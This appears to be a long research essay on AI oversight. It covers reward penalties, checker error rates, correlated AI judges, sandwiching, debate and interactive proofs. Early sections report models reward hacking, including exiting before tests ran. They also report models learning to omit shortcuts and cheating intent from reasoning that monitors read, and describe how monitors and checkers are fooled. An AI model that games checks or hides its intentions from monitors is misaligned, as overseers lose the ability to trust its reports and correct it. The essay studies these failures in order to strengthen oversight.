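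Grok 4.20, whose training penalised undesirable behaviour, did much better on both tests, although xAI thought the gain in honesty might come from better instruction-following. But the penalty seems to have made little difference on another sycophancy test. xAI added opposite user beliefs to conversations, such as that aliens are or aren't real, and measured how often the model's answers differed substantially. The rate was 36% for Grok 4 and 35% for Grok 4.20. The training apparently taught the model to resist a plainly wrong suggestion, but not to treat users with different opinions the same way.

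### When a penalty hides the problem

Penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to stop mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

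Google also found that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

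Shortcuts might have become more common anyway as training went on, but the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

OpenAI had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). A model in training had learned to pass coding tasks by making the program exit before all the tests had run. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of such cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised reasoning that showed an intent to cheat, the model kept cheating but eventually stopped stating that intent in its reasoning.

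xAI has not said whether the language model that penalises Grok's undesirable behaviour reads Grok's written reasoning. If it does, Grok could learn to leave evidence of bad intentions out of that reasoning, and a low rate of stated bad intentions would mean little. xAI acknowledges a similar limit in its audits of Grok 4.20. The model mentioned in 9% of them that it might be being tested, and xAI noted that it could also have suspected this without writing it down.

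### Grok 4.7's length penalty

A penalty can also discourage work that the developer wants. The length penalty that may have delayed Grok 4.7 could be an example. 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026) reported that Musk suggested the penalty as a possible cause when he postponed the model, and that he said it needed a few more days.

Such a penalty would explain both reported faults, giving up early on hard problems and checking work carelessly. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. If a hard problem takes 60,000 tokens and the model then has a 50% chance of solving it, trying scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points on average. Giving up after 1,000 tokens scores −0.01, so the model does better by giving up.

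Checking can also lower the score. If a check takes 10,000 tokens and raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 88%, it gains 0.08 points but incurs a penalty of 0.10. Halving the penalty reverses both results, so that the hard problem is worth 0.2 points and the check adds a net 0.03. A modest mistake in setting the penalty could therefore have produced both of the problems reported for Grok 4.7, even if the checker that marks the answers had no faults.

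SpaceXAI said at release that Grok 4.7 works longer on difficult tasks and is better at verifying its own work. It scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-hour work at a computer's command line, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. A gain like this would be expected if the model no longer gives up early, but its larger base model and longer reinforcement learning run could also explain it.

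No one has published a measure of Grok's self-checking. A useful one would count how many of its own mistakes Grok corrects and how many correct answers it changes to wrong ones. FalseClaimBench results for Grok 4.7 would also help. SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed whether it changed the length penalty before the release.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers can keep some checks out of the reward. If a model's score rises on the visible checks but not on the hidden ones, the model has probably learned to exploit the visible ones. In the example above, the training checker passed 92% of the answers to hard tasks. A hidden checker with the same 5% error rate, but with errors unrelated to the training checker's, would pass only about 30%, close to the 27% that were actually correct.

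This works only if the hidden checker misses different errors from the one used in training. If it accepts the same wrong answers, the hidden score will also be 92%. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best hidden score is selecting for whatever those tests reward, including any wrong answers they accept.

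Using several checkers makes exploitation harder. If an answer has to pass two checkers with unrelated errors, and each passes 5% of wrong answers, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. The chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong answers gets through falls from 64% to 5%. False alarms also increase. If each checker rejects 5% of correct answers, the two together reject almost 10%. If the checkers are models from the same family, they may share so many errors that the second adds little.

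Periodically replacing the checker takes less compute than running two at once. But a trick that the old checker caught can come back if the new one misses it, so developers should keep the examples that exposed earlier tricks and test every new checker on them. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they added empty responses, labelled as wrong, to their judge's training data. The judge became much harder to fool with such responses, but it may still be vulnerable to tricks that nobody has found yet.

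AI models can help look for such tricks. SpaceXAI has an internal test, based on the work of its engineers, that includes diagnosing reward hacking in training runs and auditing training data. The test has only 29 tasks, and according to the company's chart, all five models tested, including Grok 4.5, scored roughly 40% to 60%. A model that scores in that range could suggest where to look, but people would still have to confirm what it found and search for what it missed.

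Human auditors should examine answers that the checker has recently accepted from the current model, because the model's mistakes change during training. They also need enough time and tools to establish the truth. Otherwise, convincing wrong answers may mislead them, as happened to the people in Wen and colleagues' study. A few hundred careful audits can't score 8 million attempts, but a developer can use them to decide when to stop a run or repair a checker. If the developer then uses the auditors' verdicts as rewards, it needs new audits to find out whether the model has merely learned to satisfy the auditors.

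Someone should also inspect the checker's settings. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found an error in the refusal results it had published for earlier models. The test contained harmful requests in several languages, but the company had run only the English ones.

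## Measuring how often the assisted overseer is wrong

Measuring how often an assisted overseer accepts wrong steps or rejects correct ones requires testing it on steps whose correctness is already known.

### Where the right answers come from

The easiest method is to insert errors. A researcher takes work that seems correct, changes something, and counts how often the overseer finds the change. OpenAI tested CriticGPT this way. Because the researcher knows what was changed, it is clear which inserted errors the overseer missed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in research papers. All the AI reviewers struggled with errors of omission, and they all missed the same seven of the 100 errors. The test did not measure false alarms. To measure those, the overseer must also review unaltered work without knowing which work has been altered.

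Experts can instead label a model's real output, as the mathematicians did for *Hard2Verify*. This measures both kinds of mistake on natural errors, but it takes a lot of labelling when errors are rare. If 2% of steps are wrong, 1,000 labelled steps contain only 20 errors. An overseer who finds 16 of them has caught 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Narrowing that range to about eight percentage points either way takes 100 errors, or 5,000 labelled steps.

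Labels can also be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave AI reviewers pairs of hardware designs, one of which had failed a simulation. In six of the first 120 pairs, the "faulty" design worked the same as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half the faults that the reviewers had apparently missed. For judgements, there may be no single right label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) criticises averaging several people's ratings, for example of how concise a summary is, and treating the average as the truth.

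A third design, called sandwiching, tests whether AI help can make up for a lack of expertise. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version. The researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants then do the task with help from the model but not from experts. The researchers use the experts' answers only to score the result.

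Bowman and colleagues used specialised exam questions (MMLU) and questions about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read (QuALITY):

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. But only four people did each task, they learned the right answer after every question, and the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. When the four people's combined answer on MMLU had the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

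Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*, a study of 192 people. They chose subjects few participants would know much about (law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban) and a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

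Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On MMLU, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that participants did well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works on an exam, but it doesn't catch the model's mistakes on subjects the person doesn't know, and it will help less as models know more. A sandwiching test should therefore report the model's own score, so readers can see whether people improved on it.

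Later researchers have moved the design closer to the work of a tutor who reviews code. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has people without enough software expertise direct a model on a software task, and judges success by how close they come to the results of expert supervision.

### Why inserted errors can be easier to find

Suppose a researcher tests a checker on the bus answer by changing the yearly diesel consumption in step 8 from 20,000 litres to 5,280. Step 10 still gives a saving of 10,000 a year, which no longer follows from step 8, so a program that recomputes step 10 will detect the mismatch. When Grok itself treats gallons as litres, it uses 5,280 in every later step, so the answer contains no such mismatch.

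Mahmud compared natural and inserted faults on 42 hardware designs. Each design had one version with a fault that a model made while writing it, and another in which a program had changed a single operator. Twelve AI reviewers missed the natural fault in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the inserted fault in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that inserted faults are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's own fault sits in code that the model wrote to look right.

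Careful insertion can reduce or reverse the difference in difficulty between inserted and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with the deliberately subtle bugs inserted for CriticGPT than with natural bugs, all of which a person had already caught. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), three programs for finding errors in tables did about as well on errors generated by a model as on real ones.

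The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a checker catches 95% of arithmetic errors and 30% of omissions. It will catch 82% of inserted errors if 80% of them are arithmetic and the rest are omissions, but only 43% of Grok's natural errors if 80% of those are omissions and the rest are arithmetic. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, describes a compromise between natural and inserted errors, in which testers set up conditions that make a model more likely to go wrong and then collect its genuine mistakes. The mix is still artificial, but the individual errors are realistic.

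### What 65 flags do to a reviewer

A catch rate of 80% sounds good, but its practical value depends on how rare errors are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the wrong steps and flags 5% of the correct ones by mistake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

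Only about a quarter of the 65 flags are real errors. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need almost 11 hours to check them all, and would spend more than eight of those hours on steps that were fine. That is still far less than the 167 hours it would take to review every step.

The greater danger is that a tutor who has seen dozens of false alarms starts to dismiss flags at a glance. If the tutor then recognises only half of the 16 real errors the checker flagged, together they catch 8 of the 20. A developer who reports the checker's 80% would be overstating the combined detection rate, which is 40%.

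Cutting false alarms raises the share of flags that are real much more than catching more errors would. A checker that caught all 20 errors but still flagged 5% of correct steps would raise 69 flags, of which 29% would be real. If it caught 16 errors but flagged only 1% of correct steps, it would raise 26 flags, of which 62% would be real.

AI reviewers differ widely in how often they reject correct work. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both missed 3.5% of the faulty designs, but GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of the correct ones and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 1.8%. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 steps contained errors, GPT-5.4 would flag about 300 steps and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 37, and each would catch 19 of the errors.

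A flag can also be right by accident. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty, but identified the fault in only 41% of them. A tutor who checks a wrong explanation may well conclude that the design is sound, so a test should count a flag as a catch only when the stated reason is correct.

Commercial products have similar problems. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audited a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. On one set of questions, it withheld 49% of its correct answers. A new rule, based mainly on whether five attempts at the same question agreed, reduced this to 8.8%. Of the answers the new rule passed without a warning, 95.7% were right, compared with 92.6% of all answers.

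Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The checker in the table gives the right verdict on 94.7% of steps, but a checker that never flagged anything would score 98%. Agreement between two judges can also be high simply because both give the same verdict most of the time. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an automatic measure and an AI judge that each decide whether answers rest on evidence. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, but the measure approved 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed about 75.4% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

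### Whether tools help AI judges

Tools should reduce both kinds of mistake, at least on steps that a tool can check. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly by having AI judges choose the better of two answers. A model first decided which of three tools suited the answers: a fact checker based on SAFE, a code interpreter, or a version of the interpreter for mathematics. The judge then read the tools' results and chose. If no tool seemed useful, an ordinary judge decided.

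The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the answer known to be better. The detailed prompt had the judge write its own answer first.

| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

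The programming result without tools is worse than chance. The wrong solutions all came from GPT-4, and the judges tended to prefer them to the correct ones, perhaps because models favour text that resembles their own. Running the code largely overcame that preference.

On factual answers, the better prompt produced most of the gain without any tool. Mahmud found something similar with GPT-4.1, whose accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the design's logic and give its reasons before its verdict. A developer who adds tools to a poorly prompted judge may therefore credit the tools with an improvement that a better prompt would have produced with little effort.

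Tools did not always help. On 116 arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than all of them. A model that misreads a problem will probably write a program that solves the misread version. On easy programming tasks, where good judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspected that running the code had introduced noise.

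They also inspected 30 failures on general tasks. The judge had used an unsuitable tool in 9 of them and was wrong both with and without tools in 18, with some failures counted in both groups. Giving GPT-4o search and code without the steps that guided their use brought no notable gain. Themis, the earlier reward model that calls tools, did no better than chance on their data, although they acknowledged that their own set-up might be the cause.

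The factual result may be too optimistic for natural errors, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand. The models are also old. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) extends the experiment without repeating it. AI judges decided whether proposed antibodies met requirements that software can measure. When the judges could use that software, their verdicts largely matched those of fixed programs. This is reassuring, but a developer could use the programs alone in such cases.

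*AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that can act in the environment where the work was done, found that more reasoning did not reliably improve them. GPT-5-mini generally did better at medium effort than at low, but high effort did not consistently improve it further, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning switched on. Most of the evidence concerns only two kinds of tool, code execution and search. These dominated in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that classified the tools of 34 such judges.

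### Errors that checkers share

A second checker seems an obvious way to find the four errors that the first one missed. If each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%, which is less than one error in 20. But if the second checker misses 60% of what the first one missed, both miss 12%, or between two and three errors in 20. The correlation between their misses is then

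(0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, reports that the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps, but at a correlation of 0.34, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would still both miss 9.4% of them, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

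Larger panels bring quickly diminishing returns. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

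Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many items. Panels can also be useful, since the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 votes but together beat every individual judge.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied how such similarity distorts a judge's scores. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

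In one study, all nine models tested as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and they caution that their results show correlation, not causation.

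Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend among more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even across companies. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised decision models and language models erred on many of the same items, and that this remained true of each company's more capable models.

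### When Grok checks Grok

A Grok model that checks Grok's work is the least independent checker available. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models, none of them Grok, as both solvers and checkers. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model.

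Part of the explanation may be that modern models already check themselves while they work. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families. If Grok 4.7 also does this, having it check its answers again might add little.

Asking the same model several times doesn't correct its errors. When Mahmud had each of three models judge every design five times, a model's five votes were identical for 93% to 94% of the designs, and majority voting did not improve accuracy.

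A tool makes the check more independent of Grok, but not fully independent. A program crashes or gives a wrong result no matter who wrote it, but somebody still has to choose what to run. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A query that counts the rows with that state in the location column returns 2. The true answer is 213. The query undercounts because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in each site's code. The database runs the query correctly, so a second model that writes the same query will get the same wrong answer.

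Suppose that 12 of Grok's 20 errors are slips in calculation and 8 are misreadings of a question or a source. A program catches all 12 slips, whichever model sets up the check. About five errors remain if Grok sets it up and repeats 60% of its misreadings, compared with two or three if another company's model sets it up and repeats 30% of them. A developer could measure these percentages by collecting steps that Grok got wrong and having both models check them with the same tools.

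New data makes a check more independent than new software does, as the city's fuel accounts did for the gallon mistake.

### Figures a developer should publish

Developers seldom publish enough to judge a checker. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reviews several tests that use AI judges to assess how agents call tools, and finds that each gives the judge's reliability as a single overall figure from a small sample. SpaceXAI's hallucination rate for Grok likewise comes without the error rates of the grader behind it. For an assisted overseer, a useful minimum would be:

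- the number of steps tested, how many were wrong, who established this, and how often those people disagreed
- the share of wrong steps accepted and the share of correct steps rejected, each with its margin of error, for natural and inserted errors separately
- the same two rates for each kind of step (source, execution, formal and judgement)
- the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, people with the AI, and experts on the same steps
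- the number of flags per 1,000 steps, the share that were real errors, and the reviewers' time per real error found
- the models and tools that did the checking, and the share of Grok's own errors that each checker accepted
- the date of the test and the version of Grok that produced the steps, because a new model makes different mistakes

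## Work that neither tools nor people can check directly

Measuring an overseer's error rate requires knowing which steps are wrong. For some work, nobody knows this or can find out in time. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* mentions one possible case, in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, making it very hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended.

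### The argument that tools will not be enough

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may soon be unable to test the best models in the usual way. They would struggle to write questions that these models get wrong, confirm the right answers, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

They think tools only postpone the point at which people can no longer check the work. A calculator, search engine or AI assistant lets a person verify more, but the person still has to operate it correctly, interpret its output and trust that it works. Longer solutions require more of this effort, until it becomes too much for anyone. They see similar limits for proof assistants. Many tasks are hard to formalise, the specification may be wrong, and if a formal proof is too long to read, people seem to be left trusting the AI that wrote it.

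Their alternative relies on the fact that a specific error can be easy to confirm even when the whole solution is too hard to judge. Few people can certify a 50-page proof, but many more can check whether a proposed counterexample refutes one of its claims.

In one experiment, eight models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models looked for faults, and a single confirmed fault removed the question. Each model then answered the others' surviving questions, and a question's author could object to an answer by pointing to a specific error or gap. The two models argued for up to five turns each, and then the uninvolved models voted on the objection. If the voters disagreed, a person decided. An answer counted as correct if no objection to it succeeded.

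The researchers turned these results into ratings with a formula similar to the one used for chess players:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

Here β is the strength of the model that answers and θ is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the answer has a 50% chance of surviving, and when β exceeds θ by 2, it has an 88% chance. The method estimates both values from the results, so nobody has to rate the questions' difficulty in advance.

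The resulting ranking of the models matched their rankings on three mathematics competitions fairly well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. It also barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could judge such disputes between models much stronger than themselves. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 scored cases, so replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking.

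The human judges' task was also hard. They had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use AI models to help them, but they still spent roughly half an hour on each dispute. In total, they spent about 90 hours on what appear to have been 186 disputes, including those from preliminary runs.

An answer that survives may still be wrong. The researchers looked for surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one must be wrong. They found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall but in at most 0.4% of pairs from the four strongest models. This may mean that strong models leave few errors undetected, or that they make the same errors, since identical wrong answers don't contradict each other.

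### If AI also operates the tools

The argument is weaker when an AI agent runs the tools. The agent can make 10,000 searches or test runs without fatigue, and ordinary code can read a pass-or-fail result. Longer work also doesn't require more trust in a tool with fixed rules. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a ten-line proof and a million-line proof. A person who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, so the objection about unreadable proofs is too strong. In Wesselink and colleagues' Dafny workflow, for instance, the person mainly reviewed the algorithm and its contract.

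People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and to judge the steps that no tool can settle. If a piece of work has 10,000 steps and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 1,667 hours. If tools settle 98% of the steps, the person's share falls to about 33 hours, but it rises to 1,667 hours again if the work grows to 500,000 steps. In this example, the tools let a person oversee 50 times as much work in the same time, but the hours needed still grow with the amount of work.

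If the agent decides which steps a tool can settle, those decisions also need checking, because it may wrongly put a difficult judgement among the 98%, where the person will never see it. Random samples can catch this mistake if it happens often, but they are unlikely to find a single decisive one among half a million steps.

### Work with no single wrong step

Checking work by pointing to a specific error requires an error that can be identified. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that some fields, including those that depend on subjective evaluation, often lack errors that a judge can confirm from a short excerpt.

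An answer can get every step right and still address the wrong question. Grok compared a new electric bus with a new diesel one, but the city might do better to keep its old buses for another two years. Correcting the fuel price or the discount rate would not reveal this. A rival AI could suggest keeping the old buses, but the overseer would have to judge whether that was realistic, which may take as much knowledge of the city as answering the original question.

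Design choices are also hard to check directly. A program can pass all its tests and still have a structure that makes every later change difficult. Reviewers may disagree about whether it does, and it may take years to find out.

Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sensible. On yes-or-no questions where a guess is right half the time, it takes about 100 outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. For questions about the 2030s, those outcomes would come too late to help anyone who has to decide now.

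Research judgement (choosing which problems and methods to pursue) combines all of these difficulties. It matters more as AI agents do more research, because an agent that starts from a flawed idea can spend a lot of computing time on it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,099 real research proposals to see whether models can recognise an unsound method before anyone runs the experiment.

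### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other.

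Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues report that the other 18 models, including Grok 4.5, scored within the range expected from guessing, even though some lead on tests of general agentic work. With so few pairs of proposals, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little.

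Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would reach it about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests it was doing more than guessing.

Fable 5 also got 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a bias that is fairly easy to reduce.

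The 77% also needs some care, since it describes pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a clear preference. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as misreading the proposal (17%). Others, which more careful reading won't settle, arose because researchers had different expectations about how a technique would work (23%) or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

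The researchers had about 18 minutes to score each set of three proposals, then about 12 to discuss it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones produced better research.

Other tests compare models' predictions with what happened later. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations, and the models did badly. *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research judgement, since a paper can be popular without being right.

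*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models usually found the topics that people went on to study but rarely the concrete approaches they took. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. An overseer who judges a proposal by how well it is written would therefore tend to overrate the AI's work.

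### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. Two models defend different answers and take turns criticising each other. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards that model. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, both models should learn to argue for the truth.

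A debate can also make a long argument short enough to judge. Suppose one model presents an argument of 1,024 steps and a second model has detected an error in one of them. The second model identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in theory, a judge with little computing time can use a debate between two models to settle any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory (PSPACE, in technical terms). The result assumes that one of the models argues for the correct answer. The judge won't hear that answer if both models have learned the same falsehood or both benefit from hiding the truth.

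An honest model can also lose when a dishonest opponent presents a long argument whose conclusion is clearly false but whose faulty step is almost impossible to find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If the honest model can only guess which half of the remaining argument contains the error in each round, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the faulty step after ten rounds. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and may wrongly conclude that the whole argument is sound.

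The best-known experiments date from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate also helped weak AI judges when they couldn't see the text, but it didn't help consistently on other tasks.

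Access to a hidden story gives the honest debater a strong advantage, because the debater can quote a passage that settles the question. With forecasts and research proposals, there is usually no such passage to quote. The trial by Carro and colleagues, which used little-known scientific and technical topics, gave less consistent results.

### Questioning a model that cannot remember the last question

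Guan and colleagues drop debate's assumption that one of the models is truthful. They build on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover about the result of a long computation. The verifier can be a person or a smaller AI model, and the prover is the model being examined. Their method, a rewindable interactive proof, lets the verifier return the prover to an earlier state.

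One example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the answer by reading everything, but that would be very expensive for a single training label. The computation also relies on outside queries, such as requests for a human judgement or a database entry. Theorists call the source of these answers an oracle, and assume that anyone can query it but nobody can inspect how it works.

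Classical proof systems don't work directly in this setting. The best-known ones translate a computation into algebra, which lets the verifier test a huge calculation at a few random points. But nobody can write a formula for a person's judgements or for everything a database might return. The classical theorems still hold if the verifier also gets a suitable algebraic extension of the oracle, which here is the person or database, but we don't have such an extension for an expert who reads company records.

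No method can efficiently verify every computation that uses outside queries. Suppose a model has searched a million emails and reports that none mentions a bribe. One email could make the report false, and the verifier would have to read nearly all of them to be sure of finding it.

Checking is easier when changing a few answers can't change the result. Suppose the model reports that most of the million emails mention a certain product, when only 40% do. To support its report, the model has to give false answers about at least 100,000 emails. A verifier who checks 50 emails at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of them. Guan and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. In this example, ε is about 10%.

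The prover also has to show that its answers about the emails lead to the reported result. Once it has filled in all the answers, computing the result is an ordinary calculation with no outside queries, so algebraic proof methods work again.

The full list of answers may be too long for the verifier to receive or read. If the verifier asks for individual entries instead, a dishonest prover can adapt each reply to earlier questions. Other proof systems prevent this with cryptography, or with several provers that can't communicate. With an AI model, the verifier can save the model's state just after it has computed the list and restore that state before each question. The model's replies then can't depend on the other questions, so it can do no better than a prover that had fixed the whole list in advance.

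The main theorem concerns a computation with n input bits, m output bits and S elementary operations. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it gives these guarantees:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier. A dishonest one succeeds with a probability of at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power.
- The verifier's running time is proportional to n + m + 1/ε, and it makes about 1/ε outside queries.
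- The honest prover's running time is proportional to n + m + S + 1/ε.
- The verifier first has to process the description of the computation, which takes time proportional to n + m + S but only has to happen once.

A one-in-three chance of deception sounds high, but repetition reduces it quickly. After ten independent runs it is about 1 in 59,000.

The researchers tested the protocol on computations that made between 256 and 67 million queries to an outside program that recognises handwritten digits from a few pixels. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, with about a one in a trillion risk of being deceived. So few queries are enough only when the result would still hold if a large share of the answers were wrong. If it could tolerate only 1% wrong answers, random sampling would need about 2,800 queries for the same certainty, still a tiny share of 67 million. The verifier saved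 time only on computations with more than about 7 million queries, and on the largest it took an eighth as long as direct evaluation.

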